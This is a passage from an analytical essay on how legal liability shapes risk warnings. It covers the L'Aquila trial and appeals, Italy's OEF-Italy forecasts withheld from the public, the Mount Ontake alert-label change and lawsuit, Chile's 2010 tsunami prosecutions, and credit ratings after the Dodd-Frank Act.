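In November 2014 the Court of Appeal in L'Aquila acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two. It judged each defendant separately and measured the scientists against the science of the time, as the defence had asked Billi to do. By that standard it found no fault in what they had said at the meeting. It also held that informing the public was the job of the civil protection service. Galluccio had already made a similar point about the trial judgment, noting that the Major Risks Commission had no specific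 duty to inform the population and addressed its advice only to the national civil protection service.

None of this helped De Bernardinis, because he had spoken to the public on behalf of the service before hearing the experts, and his claim about energy had no scientific basis. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022) describes his sentence as punishment for reassuring citizens with his words.

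The chief prosecutor in L'Aquila, Romolo Como, challenged the acquittals in March 2015. The Supreme Court upheld both the acquittals and the remaining conviction that November, and filed its reasons in March 2016 as judgment no. 12478. Its rule was much narrower than Billi's. Scientists who advise the authorities in a meeting are judged on whether their advice was scientifically sound. An official who speaks to the public can be criminally negligent if he tells people they are safe without a scientific basis and the evidence shows that particular people stayed in danger because they believed him.

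In the end, the courts convicted De Bernardinis for repeating the mistaken energy theory but did not convict the experts who let it pass, which leaves an awkward question about the scientists' silence. De Bernardinis maintained that he got the theory from researchers at the national geophysics institute. Bertolaso testified that he had repeated it dozens of times and that no scientist had ever contradicted him. At the trial, Boschi said that a swarm makes a large earthquake neither more nor less likely, and Eva strongly rejected the theory. If either of them had said so plainly on 31 March, someone might have corrected the interview.

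### The civil suits

Before the criminal trial opened, some relatives of the dead were also seeking 22.5 million euros in compensation from the Prime Minister's office, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto, famiglie vittime danni L'Aquila*. Billi's judgment then ordered advance payments to families, but the acquittals removed the basis for many of these payments. In spring 2015 Franco Gabrielli, by then the head of civil protection, gave some families 30 days to return the money with interest, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *L'Aquila, Protezione Civile a terremotati*.

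Later suits concerned the victims' own behaviour. In October 2022 Monica Croci, a civil judge in L'Aquila, awarded damages over the collapse of a six-storey building in via Campo di Fossa, where 29 people had died. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, giudice taglia risarcimento* reports that she cut the damages by about 30% because she found the victims at fault for not leaving after two strong tremors. Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer whose daughter Ilaria died there, told the news agency ANSA that the opposite was true. VelvetMag's *Terremoto L'Aquila, vittime concorso colpa* (2022) quotes her as saying that the young people went to bed because they had heard that more small tremors meant more energy discharged.

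Ten years earlier, Billi had attributed six of the deaths in that building, including Ilaria's, to the experts' reassurance. Croci was ruling on a collapsed building and Billi on a meeting, so they faced different legal questions, but they gave opposite accounts of why the same people were indoors.

Another civil ruling, in 2024, refused compensation to the families of a group of students who died. According to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024), the judges considered the students incautious. The judges also found that the evidence had refuted, or at least not confirmed, the theory that the experts had set out from the start to calm the population and play down their data. They made an exception for De Bernardinis, who they said had contributed nothing scientific to the meeting.

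### A trial of science or a trial of reassurance

People who call L'Aquila a trial of science can find a good argument in Billi's own text. He wrote that he was not putting science on trial, yet he decided which scientific statements were adequate. He condemned an accurate sentence about swarms and a defensible one about short-term risk, and he defended a failed forecast against the seismologists who disowned it. If judges may do this, being right does not protect a scientist from conviction. The appeal court effectively agreed, because it returned to the scientific standard and acquitted on that basis.

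The best argument that this was a trial of false reassurance begins with Bertolaso's telephone call, in which he announced the conclusion of the experts' meeting before it was held. De Bernardinis also broadcast much the same conclusion before the meeting. The experts then heard the energy theory, and those who thought it wrong did not clearly say so. People in L'Aquila had a crude but effective way of protecting themselves, and witnesses testified that some gave it up because of what they had been told. This argument does not depend on anyone being able to predict earthquakes.

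The second reading fits the final result much better, since the only conviction left is for reassurance. That does not show that the six scientists joined a plan to calm the public. Bertolaso's call shows what he wanted from them, but the civil judges in 2024 found no proof that they shared his aim. The first reading remains a fair criticism of Billi's judgment, which stood for two years and is the part of the case most people outside Italy heard about.

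### What it means for wording

Under the earlier model, Billi's severity towards vagueness would push assessors to over-warn. After the appeal, vagueness again carried little legal risk, at least for scientists who speak in a meeting. Telling people that there is no danger, which was not among the five ways to report a 2% risk, still carried a high legal risk. An assessor who followed the final rulings closely would therefore have a strong legal reason to avoid promising safety, but little legal reason to avoid giving numbers.

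No court in the case punished anyone for publishing a probability. The national geophysics institute had kept its probabilistic ten-year earthquake forecasts on a public website since 2005, and Billi criticised the experts for leaving them out of the discussion.

That is encouraging for people who want assessors to give numbers, but one Italian case is limited evidence. None of the defendants had given a figure for the coming days, so the courts never had to decide how to treat an assessor who published a small probability before a disaster. The causal argument also depended on unusual facts, especially a local habit of running outside, which made it possible to say what the victims would otherwise have done. A court in another country, or one dealing with a risk that gives people nothing obvious to do, might not find causation at all. Later Italian assessors may also have reacted to the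 six-year sentences without reading the reasons for them.

Two details in Billi's judgment should also worry anyone who plans to publish numbers. He used Boschi's 1995 figure against him, so an old probability can become evidence if its author later says something less alarming. He also held that describing the probability as low, without giving a number, had reassured people as effectively as flat denials. If the experts had announced a 0.1% chance of a strong earthquake that week, residents might well have gone to bed anyway. The three rulings don't settle whether the figure would have protected the experts.

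## How Italian earthquake forecasting changed after 2012

When the experts met in L'Aquila in March 2009, Italy had no official procedure for calculating the chance of a large earthquake in the coming days. On 1 January 2013, ten weeks after the trial court convicted the experts, the national geophysics institute began running a system that calculates this chance every night for almost the whole country. Ten years later the public still could not see the results, and seismologists who worked on the system named the law as a major obstacle.

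After the verdict, these seismologists calculated explicit probabilities more regularly than before, so they did not become vaguer, but they showed the probabilities to very few people. What Italy did before the prosecution, and what other countries did without one, can help show whether fear of liability explains this.

### From small tremors to a weekly probability

In operational earthquake forecasting, scientists keep updating the probability of damaging earthquakes over days or weeks, and an official body passes the results on to the communities at risk. This definition comes from *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), which the Italian government requested from the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting after L'Aquila. The commission distinguished a forecast, which gives a probability, from a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen. It found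 no reliable method of short-term prediction.

Forecasts are possible because earthquakes cluster. In the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS, every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more in turn. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, write the expected rate of earthquakes at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ).

The background rate μ covers earthquakes that no earlier one triggered. The sum adds a contribution from each past earthquake, with magnitude mᵢ and time tᵢ. κ grows exponentially with magnitude, so a magnitude 5 earthquake adds much more than a magnitude 3. g shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so an earthquake adds about a tenth as much after ten days as after one.

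The model draws the size of each new earthquake from the same distribution, regardless of earlier earthquakes. In that distribution, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude. A swarm therefore increases the number of draws but does not make any single draw more likely to be a large earthquake.

Suppose the model's forecast for the area near a town is 0.03 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in a quiet week and three in a week during a swarm. If about one in 1,000 of these reaches magnitude 6, the expected number of magnitude 6 earthquakes is 0.00003 in the quiet week and 0.003 during the swarm. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number, and this almost equals n when n is small. The weekly chance therefore rises a hundredfold, from 0.003% to 0.3%, but a magnitude 6 earthquake remains unlikely. These figures are invented, but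 the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting reports the same pattern in real forecasts, where short-term probabilities vary enormously but typically stay below 1% per day.

Experience in California supports this. Since 1991 a council of experts there has used a scale based on the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake within three days. In almost 20 years its estimate never reached the top level of 25%, and it passed 5% only twice.

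A few months after the L'Aquila earthquake, Warner Marzocchi and his colleague Anna Maria Lombardi calculated what a clustering model would have forecast. According to Cartlidge's *How to forecast an earthquake*, a few hours before the main shock the model would have put the odds of a powerful earthquake within 10 kilometres of the city in the next three days at about 1 in 1,000. The long-term odds were 1 in 200,000, so the danger had risen about 200-fold. But a city that evacuated whenever the odds reached 1 in 1,000 would do so needlessly 999 times out of 1,000.

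The 200-fold figure depends on the starting point. The 15% ten-year forecast that Judge Billi cited against the experts equals about 1 in 7,500 over three days, and compared with that, the danger had risen only seven- or eightfold. The two long-term figures probably cover different areas, but residents told only of a 200-fold rise could not know what it was measured against. The probability itself is more useful to them than the multiple.

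The experts at the meeting also could not have quoted the 1 in 1,000 figure. Marzocchi and Lombardi calculated it for the last hours before the earthquake, which struck almost a week after the meeting. The institute produced its first daily forecasts as a scientific test on 7 April, the day after the earthquake.

### The advice to publish

The government authorised the international commission two weeks after the earthquake. Thomas Jordan, a seismologist at the University of Southern California, chaired it, and its ten members included Marzocchi and Ian Main. Guido Bertolaso, who had called the L'Aquila visit a media operation, appointed the members.

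The commission advised the civil protection service to inform the public continuously, using probabilistic forecasts. It suggested keeping the forecasts online even when the risk was low, so that people would get used to the ordinary figures before a crisis. It also warned that rumours and amateur predictions spread when officials provide no information. Giampaolo Giuliani's predictions in L'Aquila were an example, and at least two of them were false alarms.

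The commission also recommended that an independent panel of experts interpret the forecasts and report directly to the head of civil protection. It wanted the authorities to decide in advance, after weighing costs and benefits, which precautions they would take at each probability. This would have addressed the problem Marzocchi raised in 2012, that seismologists had no accepted protocol to point to if someone accused them of negligence.

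The commission acknowledged that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to long-term hazard maps, and that government agencies had therefore been cautious about them. None of the six countries it surveyed had a complete national system. Marzocchi told Cartlidge that acting on the low probabilities in these forecasts would very likely create false alarms and raise the problem of crying wolf.

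The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting gave this advice in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), a summary of its findings released on 2 October 2009, almost two years before the trial began. The scientific case for explicit probabilities did not depend on the trial, though the trial gave the idea new publicity. *Seismologists' trial in Italy highlights need for routine earthquake forecasting, geophysicist says* (Bergeron, 2011) reported a call for regular forecasts within weeks of the trial's opening.

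### What OEF-Italy calculates, and for whom

*The establishment of an operational earthquake forecasting system in Italy* (Marzocchi, Lombardi and Casarotti, 2014) presented the new system, OEF-Italy. An experimental version had been running at the institute in Rome since 2009. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) describes how OEF-Italy works and how well it did in its first years.

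The system divides Italy into 8,993 cells, each roughly 10 kilometres across. It leaves out Sardinia, which has too few earthquakes to calibrate the models, and the area around Etna, where magma causes many of the tremors. It combines three kinds of clustering model into a forecast for the next seven days, which it updates every midnight and after every earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more. The institute and the civil protection service agreed on the seven-day period. Users can look up the probability of an earthquake above magnitude 4 or 5.5, or of shaking above a certain strength. They can also draw a circle or rectangle on a map to see the current probability for that area and its history since 2009.

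These are explicit probabilities for a defined event, place and period. In 2014, while the system was still in beta testing, the California broadcaster KQED reproduced a sample map for the first week of that year and pointed out how small the odds were.

Since 2015 the institute has regularly sent the forecasts only to the Major Risks Commission, which gets a report every four months, daily reports during important earthquake sequences, and further reports on request. In 2023 the system was still not open to the public. Spassiani and colleagues wrote that public access was under discussion, and that the major obstacles came from a legal system that is unclear about the roles and responsibilities of the scientists involved. They added that this issue still had major consequences in Italy after the L'Aquila trial.

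This is the most direct evidence that uncertainty about liability has kept earthquake probabilities from the Italian public. People who know the system from the inside wrote it more than eight years after the appeal court acquitted the scientists. However, they do not name a law, a legal opinion or a decision not to publish. Their only reference is an article about the trial by Marzocchi, one of the 2023 paper's four co-authors. He wrote it in 2012, the year he told Lucibella that he was scared to say anything. The passage shows that these seismologists still feared liability, but it does not show how large the real legal exposure was or who decided to keep the map closed.

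### How good the forecasts were

An agency might also withhold forecasts because they are poor. Spassiani and colleagues examined the period from January 2013 to May 2020, when the system issued 3,407 forecasts for every cell and 172 shallow earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more struck inside the grid.

Researchers first checked whether earthquakes had occurred in as many cells as the system forecast. They used the system's probabilities to simulate 10,000 earthquake records and compared these with the real one. More cells had earthquakes than the forecasts implied, mainly because of errors during the destructive sequence that began near Amatrice in central Italy in August 2016. Right after a large shock, the seismic network misses many smaller ones, so the models have too little data and underestimate how many earthquakes will follow.

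When the team excluded the day after each of the six strongest shocks, the forecasts matched the observations. Excluding those days is a sensible way to find the cause of the error, but they are also the days when residents would most want a forecast. The team concluded that the system still needs manual corrections in the first hours of a strong sequence. Marzocchi was more positive in the abstract of an earlier conference talk, *Progresses and challenges for Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (2017), calling the forecasts of the sequence's largest earthquakes reliable and skilful.

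The team then turned the probabilities into alarms. If every cell with a weekly probability above 0.01% counts as an alarm, the alarms cover about 5% of all cells and weeks but catch about 80% of the cases in which an earthquake struck. Random alarms with the same coverage would catch only 5%. But the system still raises roughly 1,000 alarms for every success. Lowering the threshold to 0.0028% catches 95% of cases, but gives more than 4,000 false alarms per success. The team used the 0.01% threshold only as an illustration, and said that choosing a real one is not a task for scientists because it involves social and political judgments.

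These results are for magnitude 4, and the probabilities for a destructive earthquake are much lower. In the cell containing Norcia, which the 2016 earthquakes hit hard, the simulated weekly chance of a magnitude 4 earthquake was below about 35% for 99% of the time. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, a 35% chance of magnitude 4 implies about a 0.4% chance of magnitude 6. Few mayors would evacuate a town at those odds, though some residents might sleep elsewhere.

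The test also provides some evidence about over-warning. If the forecasters had inflated their numbers to protect themselves, fewer earthquakes should have followed than they forecast, but there were more. This is weak evidence about fear, because equations produce the numbers and only a small official audience saw them. But it shows that a public agency can run a forecasting system for years after a famous trial without exaggerating the risk.

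### Who speaks for the Major Risks Commission

A prime ministerial decree of 7 October 2011 changed how the Major Risks Commission works. It was issued shortly after the trial opened and a year before the verdict. Franco Gabrielli explained the changes to parliament on 25 October 2012, according to the Camera dei Deputati transcript.

The commission now meets in Rome and answers written questions from the head of civil protection. Officials present the question and supply the data the experts ask for. The experts then deliberate without the officials present, which Gabrielli compared to a judges' private session, and write down their conclusions. The head of civil protection decides whether to pass the text to the other bodies in the national system. The civil protection service, not the experts, is responsible for communication.

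These rules make the events of March 2009 much harder to repeat. Under them, local politicians could not have sat in on the discussion, and an official's interview could have been checked against an agreed text. But the rules also let the head of the service, not the scientists, decide whether to pass on what the scientists wrote.

Gabrielli's example of a statement under the new rules came from the 2012 earthquakes in Emilia, in northern Italy. The commission had warned that a third fault might become active. The L'Aquila trial was under way at the time, so the risk of prosecution had not silenced the commission. But the warning, at least as Gabrielli summarised it, was vague because it named a specific danger without giving a probability. Neither an earthquake nor its absence could have refuted it. Nobody can tell whether the experts were over-warning without knowing how likely they privately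 thought the fault was to become active.

The resignations after the verdict were a clear case of assessors falling silent. Gabrielli told the deputies that the members worked without pay and received only their travel expenses. He had asked for state insurance for them and state lawyers to defend them, but had obtained neither. By his account, the members already felt unprotected, and the verdict finally led them to resign. At the time, an earthquake swarm in the Pollino mountains of southern Italy had been continuing for two years, and the service needed advice on the volcanoes around Naples.

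Few other cases link a court decision so closely to what assessors did. Still, Luciano Maiani described his resignation as a protest, and people who resign in protest may want to put pressure on the government as well as protect themselves. The loss of advice was also temporary, since the commission was receiving the institute's forecasts by 2015.

Some deputies at the hearing worried about alarms. Giuseppe Vatinno said that scientists faced a "double guillotine", because anyone who made a forecast could also be accused of causing panic. Raffaella Mariani recalled that in 1985 the minister Giuseppe Zamberletti had ordered the evacuation of 15 municipalities in Garfagnana, her home area in Tuscany, for an earthquake that did not come. Critics accused the government of spreading alarm. This false alarm was not necessarily over-warning, because the minister may have sincerely believed the danger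 justified an evacuation. Italian officials had therefore taken drastic precautions long before L'Aquila, so a large evacuation after 2012 would not prove that the verdict had made them more cautious.

Gabrielli spoke only three days after the verdict, so the hearing is better evidence of what officials feared than of what they did later. OEF-Italy stores its estimates every time it runs, so a researcher with access could do a stronger test by comparing each public statement by the Major Risks Commission with the probability the system gave that day. The members' beliefs might differ from the model's estimates, but a large and consistent gap would be hard to explain by scientific uncertainty alone.

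### What other countries tell the public

A week before the L'Aquila meeting, experts in California faced a similar problem. On 24 March 2009 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near Bombay Beach, close to the southern end of the San Andreas fault, during a swarm of more than 50 small tremors. The state's expert council met by telephone three and a half hours later. It told the emergency agency that the swarm may have raised the chance of a major earthquake to between 1% and 5% over the next several days. No such earthquake followed. The council hedged and gave a wide range, but unlike the experts in L'Aquila, it gave an explicit probability.

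California's procedures had clear flaws. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting notes that the warning took a day to reach the agency's regional offices. The state issued a public advisory after a weaker earthquake near Bombay Beach in 2001, but not in 2009. Jordan, who sat on the council, told Cartlidge that it often relied on "back of the envelope calculations". California law also gives the state immunity over earthquake warnings, so the contrast with Italy could come from the law as well as scientific custom.

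Other countries also produced short-term numbers, some of them well before L'Aquila.

| Country | Practice |
|---|---|
| United States | A public website has shown the chance of strong shaking across California since 2005, with hourly updates. After a California earthquake above magnitude 5, another service automatically posts the chance of an aftershock of magnitude 5 or more. |
| Japan | The meteorological agency has calculated the chance of large aftershocks over three or five days since 1998. A government research body publishes 10-year and 30-year probabilities for major faults. |
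| New Zealand | The geophysics institute GNS Science used forecasts to keep the public informed during the Canterbury earthquakes that began in 2010. |
| Italy | The institute has calculated weekly probabilities in real time since 2013, but the public could not see them in 2023. |

The United States and New Zealand continued to publish earthquake forecasts. Spassiani and colleagues cite research on how New Zealanders used aftershock forecasts after the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake, and an evaluation of the US Geological Survey's public forecasts for a 2019–2021 earthquake sequence in Puerto Rico.

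Published numbers can also embarrass the agencies behind them. Jordan told Cartlidge that Japan's hazard maps had implied a very low, perhaps zero, chance of an earthquake as powerful as the one that struck Tohoku in 2011. After that earthquake, University of Tokyo researchers estimated a 70% chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the Tokyo region within four years, while the government gave the same probability over 30 years. If the risk is constant over time, the university's figure implies an annual rate about seven and a half times as high. An agency might reasonably dislike such public disagreements even if nobody could sue it.

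Some countries kept their assessments private without a trial like L'Aquila's. In 2011 the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting reported that Greece's official committee had never favoured announcing earthquake predictions to the public, and that Russian expert bodies did not usually release records of their meetings. The Greek and Russian bodies mostly assessed predictions, which are less reliable than probabilistic forecasts, so they had a better reason for privacy than Italy has for keeping OEF-Italy's forecasts private.

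### How much of the silence comes from legal fear

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2009 | The L'Aquila earthquake strikes, and the government sets up the international commission. |
| October 2009 | The commission advises Italy to publish forecasts continuously. |
| September 2011 | The trial opens. |
| October 2011 | A decree makes the civil protection service responsible for communication. |
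| October 2012 | The court convicts all seven defendants, and members of the Major Risks Commission resign. |
| January 2013 | OEF-Italy begins real-time operation. |
| November 2014 | The appeal court acquits the six scientists. |
| 2015 | The institute begins regular reports to the Major Risks Commission. |
| 2023 | The public still has no access to the forecasts. |

Italy had no official short-term forecasts before the earthquake, so fear of prosecution cannot explain why it lacked them then. That fear could only have delayed their publication afterward.

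The trial may even have made some seismologists keener on numbers. Billi had complained that the experts' words gave no basis for estimating the probability. A few months later, *New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial* (Marzocchi 2013) discussed operational forecasting as a way to protect people better and possibly avoid similar accusations. Jordan said after the verdict that scientists should state odds such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 instead of a "low chance", according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Forces Geologists to Rethink Risk*. His commission had already recommended probabilities in 2009, but the verdict gave him a new argument for them. *A Risky Business* (2013) suggested that the verdicts might lead to a freer flow of information to the public, instead of only chilling it, but that freer flow has not happened with OEF-Italy.

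*Oltre il rischio sismico* (Benadusi, 2016) dates the appeal court's acquittals to 10 November 2014, and the regular reports to the Major Risks Commission began the following year. This timing is consistent with the scientists having waited for the courts. But the system was still being tested in 2014, so they may have been waiting for it to be ready.

The institute's choice of audience also closely matches the final rulings. The courts cleared the scientists who had only advised officials, and the institute now gives its numbers to a body that advises officials, not to the public. A cautious lawyer could well have recommended this, even though no court had punished anyone for publishing a probability.

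The policy of separating science from decisions would produce much the same arrangement. Under the 2011 rules, scientists assess the risk and the civil protection service decides what to communicate. That could explain why the scientists do not publish the forecasts themselves, but not why the service does not, since the international commission had advised it to publish them.

Another possible reason is that low probabilities are hard to communicate. In the abstract of his 2017 talk, Marzocchi listed the non-scientific problems as the usefulness of the forecasts, their importance for seismic risk, and the difficulty of communicating unlikely but severe events. The abstract does not mention the law, which he and his co-authors called the major obstacle in a paper six years later. He may have thought the legal problem too obvious or too delicate for a conference abstract, or it may have mattered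 less to him then. Agencies in the United States and New Zealand also find low probabilities hard to communicate but publish their forecasts anyway, so this difficulty probably does not fully explain why Italy has not published its own.

Fear of legal liability is the best-documented reason specific to Italy, and it probably helped to keep the forecasts private after 2012, though how much is unclear. The earthquake itself might have made officials wary of any public statement about small risks even if nobody had gone to court. Italy could test this by settling in law who is responsible for a published forecast. If the civil protection service then made the map public within a year or two, liability was probably the main obstacle; otherwise, the main obstacle was something else.

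## What happens to warnings when liability rises

Assessors outside Italy have also become easier to sue or prosecute, and in a few fields researchers have measured what they did afterward. The best evidence comes from American credit rating agencies. After Congress raised their liability, they gave lower ratings and refused to provide ratings for one kind of document. There is much less evidence that liability makes assessors vaguer.

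### The word "normal" at Mount Ontake

Mount Ontake, a volcano in central Japan, erupted on 27 September 2014 while hikers were on the mountain, leaving 58 people dead and five missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency, which monitors the country's volcanoes, had kept Ontake at level 1 on its five-point alert scale, for which the keyword was "normal". At level 2, the agency tells people not to approach the crater.

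The agency soon dropped that word. An expert group delivered its final report in March 2015. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *御嶽山の噴火災害を踏まえた火山情報の見直しについて* (2015), a notice on revising volcano information after the disaster, announced a new keyword on 12 May, and the agency began using it six days later. The Japan Times (2015) translated the new keyword as "be mindful that the volcano is potentially active". The agency said it wanted people to understand properly that they were dealing with an active volcano.

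By the strict definition, the new label is vaguer than the old one. An eruption counts against the label "normal", but neither an eruption nor a century of calm counts against a reminder that a volcano is potentially active. The new label also sounds slightly more alarming. It looks like a very clear example of defensive wording after a disaster.

But the new label came 20 months before the lawsuit. The families of five victims sued on 25 January 2017, asking for 140 million yen (about $1.2 million) because the agency had not raised the alert to level 2, according to The Japan Times (2017). The South China Morning Post called it the first lawsuit over the eruption. Officials might have expected a lawsuit after so many deaths, but they had little precedent to fear, because Japanese courts had rarely had to consider how far the agency was responsible for forecasting eruptions.

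The agency also had a good reason, unrelated to lawsuits, to change the label. "Normal" described the volcano's activity, but a hiker could easily take it to mean "safe". The grade stayed the same, so the public lost no information. In the same notice, the agency promised to mark its unscheduled bulletins clearly, so that readers noticed when the risk was rising, and to introduce a rapid eruption report for climbers. An agency worried mainly about lawsuits would have been unwise to promise a new warning service, since it could be sued for failing to deliver it.

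Two months later the agency raised the alert level for Meakandake, a volcano on the northern island of Hokkaido, to 2. Small earthquakes, too weak to feel, had been increasing for only two days, although observers had also confirmed more smoke near the crater. This single alert is weak evidence that the agency had lowered its threshold for warning. If the agency did lower it, the deaths at Ontake are at least as good an explanation as the prospect of a lawsuit, since nobody had sued yet.

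The lawsuit centered on the agency's written criteria for changing the alert level. According to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan, the families argued that officials had seen volcanic earthquakes increase before the eruption and should therefore have raised the level under those criteria. The families based their case against the agency on the kind of accepted protocol that Italian seismologists had lacked for their defense.

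In July 2022 a lower court dismissed the claim for damages but found that officials had breached their duty of care. On 21 October 2024 the Tokyo High Court upheld the dismissal but overturned that finding, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths*. By then 32 plaintiffs were seeking 376 million yen. Under the High Court's test, as summarised by Japan's Ministry of Justice, keeping a volcano at level 1 is unlawful only if the decision was markedly unreasonable, given what volcanologists knew at the time, the purpose of the law and the nature of the officials' work. The court therefore judges how officials made the decision rather than its outcome. The case was before the Supreme Court by September 2025, according to Particle.news' *Otaki Marks 11 Years Since Mount Ontake Eruption With Memorial*.

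These dates would allow a better test than the label. Legal exposure rose in 2017, when the families sued, and again in 2022, when the lower court found a breach. It fell in 2024, when the High Court reversed that finding. If lawsuits make volcano monitors over-warn, the share of level 2 alerts that no eruption followed should have risen after the first two dates and dropped after the third. Any effect might be small, however, because the families sued the national and prefectural governments, so a defeat would have cost the state money without sending a forecaster to prison.

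### Chile's tsunami officials

Chilean prosecutors did pursue individuals after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake of 27 February 2010. A duty officer in the navy's oceanographic service issued a tsunami alert by radio at 3.51 a.m., according to a court text from the Poder Judicial de Chile. The national emergency office cancelled the alert. About an hour after the earthquake, Patricio Rosende of the Interior Ministry dismissed "absolutely, the possibility of a tsunami" on national television, as Lavars recounts in *Chile's Tsunami and the Courtroom Battle*. The waves were already heading for the coast, and they killed at least 156 people.

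In February 2012 the attorney general announced the prosecution of eight people, including Rosende, over the failure to warn the public (AFP, *Chile to prosecute workers over lack of tsunami warning*, 2012). Four years later a court ordered the government to pay the families of 20 victims because the emergency office had cancelled the alert (AFP, *Chile ordered to pay $2.7 mn to 2010 tsunami victims*, 2016).

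All of this raised the penalty for missing an event but not for a false alarm. By the threshold formula, Chilean officials should have started ordering evacuations at lower probabilities.

Even if Chile's tsunami alerts did get faster after the charges, it would be hard to credit the prosecutors. Mariano Rojas, the head of the oceanographic service, lost his post within a week of the earthquake, and Carmen Fernández, the head of the emergency office, resigned on 10 March 2010, according to Solar Daily. So almost two years before anyone announced charges, their successors knew that a missed tsunami could end a career. The Japanese aid agency JICA also traces the need for better monitoring and warning networks in Chile to the failures of 2010, and better instruments would produce faster alerts whether or not officials feared prison. The Chilean case is therefore good evidence that legal exposure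 rose, but almost no evidence of how assessors responded.

The Chilean case includes one clear example of a vague warning, but it came before the prosecutions. The navy admitted that the information it gave President Michelle Bachelet on the night of the 2010 tsunami was "very unclear", and Bachelet concluded that no alert was necessary. The navy blamed a "diagnostic error", and the officers seem to have been confused rather than trying to protect themselves.

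### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

A credit rating grades the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade company bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, which means default. Bonds rated BBB− or above are investment grade, and those rated BB+ or below are speculative grade.

Until 2010, American rating agencies were hard to sue. They argued that ratings were opinions, which the US Constitution protects as free speech, so plaintiffs had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or had recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Few cases reached trial. After many highly rated securities defaulted in 2007 and 2008, Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The act let investors sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate reasonably, and it ended the agencies' legal protection for forward-looking statements.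 It also let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, suspend an agency's registration for a whole class of securities if its ratings proved inaccurate.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested two theories of how the Act would affect rating agencies. It might discipline them into researching borrowers more carefully and rating them more accurately. Or it might push them into rating borrowers too low, because an agency can expect a lawsuit if it gives a high rating to a company that then defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that stays solvent.

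Under the second theory, once investors realise that agencies issue some downgrades only to protect themselves, they pay less attention to every downgrade, including those based on real bad news, and so miss some of what the analysts know. The economist Stephen Morris worked out this mechanism in 2001 for an adviser who is afraid of seeming biased.

Dimitrov and colleagues compared 18,606 rating announcements for non-financial companies from January 2006 until the law passed with 8,019 from then until May 2012. The average rating rose from BB+ to BBB− after the law because the economy was recovering, and the companies' finances improved too. But among companies with similar debts, profits and share price movements, the odds of a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high after the law as before, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%.

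False warnings, which the study defines as speculative grades on bonds that do not default within a year, also became more common. Their odds were 1.84 times as high after the law, which means the probability rose by about 14 percentage points for a typical bond. The extra caution did not prevent any missed defaults by this measure, since no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment grade in either period.

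Investors also reacted less to downgrades after the law. The average fall in a company's bond price around a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the average fall in its share price from 2.5% to 1.2%, although the change for shares was only marginally significant. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly, which fits the theory, since an agency does not protect itself from lawsuits by raising a rating.

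Bond ratings resemble official risk grades more closely than any other case researchers have measured. A rating, like a volcano alert level, is an expert's public judgment about an unlikely and harmful event, placed on a fixed scale. In both cases the assessor has more to fear from a missed event than from a false alarm. Bond ratings are also easier to study because there are thousands of them, and researchers can use market prices to see how much readers learned from each change, which is very difficult to do with earthquake bulletins.

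A rating agency has to choose a grade from a fixed scale, so it cannot publish the equivalent of "the situation deserves continued attention". An agency that fears liability can lower the grade or withhold it. A study of ratings could therefore detect over-warning and silence, but was unlikely to detect vagueness.

The comparison is imperfect, mainly because companies that issue bonds pay for their own ratings, which gives rating agencies a reason to be generous that volcano monitors don't have. If ratings were too generous before 2010, the lower ratings that followed might have been a correction rather than over-warning. Investors' weaker reaction to downgrades counts against this explanation, because they should respond more to ratings that have become more accurate.

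### Was liability the cause?

The evidence about false warnings is weaker than it sounds. Suppose BB bonds have a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, and an agency correctly gives 100 bonds that grade. About 99 of those correct grades will count as false warnings. Dimitrov and colleagues concede that their definition is stringent, and they got similar results when they allowed two years for a default and when they counted only bonds rated B+ or lower. But defaults are also rare over two years. The measure is therefore close to a count of speculative grades, which they had already estimated with a different statistical model. The two models gave estimates of 1.19 and 1.84, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

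The price reactions avoid this problem, but agencies changed their ratings by fewer steps at a time after the law. A smaller downgrade should move prices less, even if investors trust it completely.

The study also had no unaffected agencies to use as a comparison, because the law applied to every agency at once, so it compared industries instead. Where Fitch had a small market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced less competition and had more future income to lose from a damaged reputation. In the quarter of industries where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a speculative grade were 2.27 times as high after the law, and the odds of a false warning were about eight times as high. In the other industries, the law had no significant effect on the level of ratings.

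The economic recovery alone does not easily explain this pattern, but the pattern also complicates the case against liability. The same law covered all industries, so fear of lawsuits by itself should have lowered ratings in all of them. The agencies seem to have reacted mainly where a lawsuit or sanction would also have cost them valuable business. In the earlier model, this means the legal part of M mattered when the reputational part was already large.

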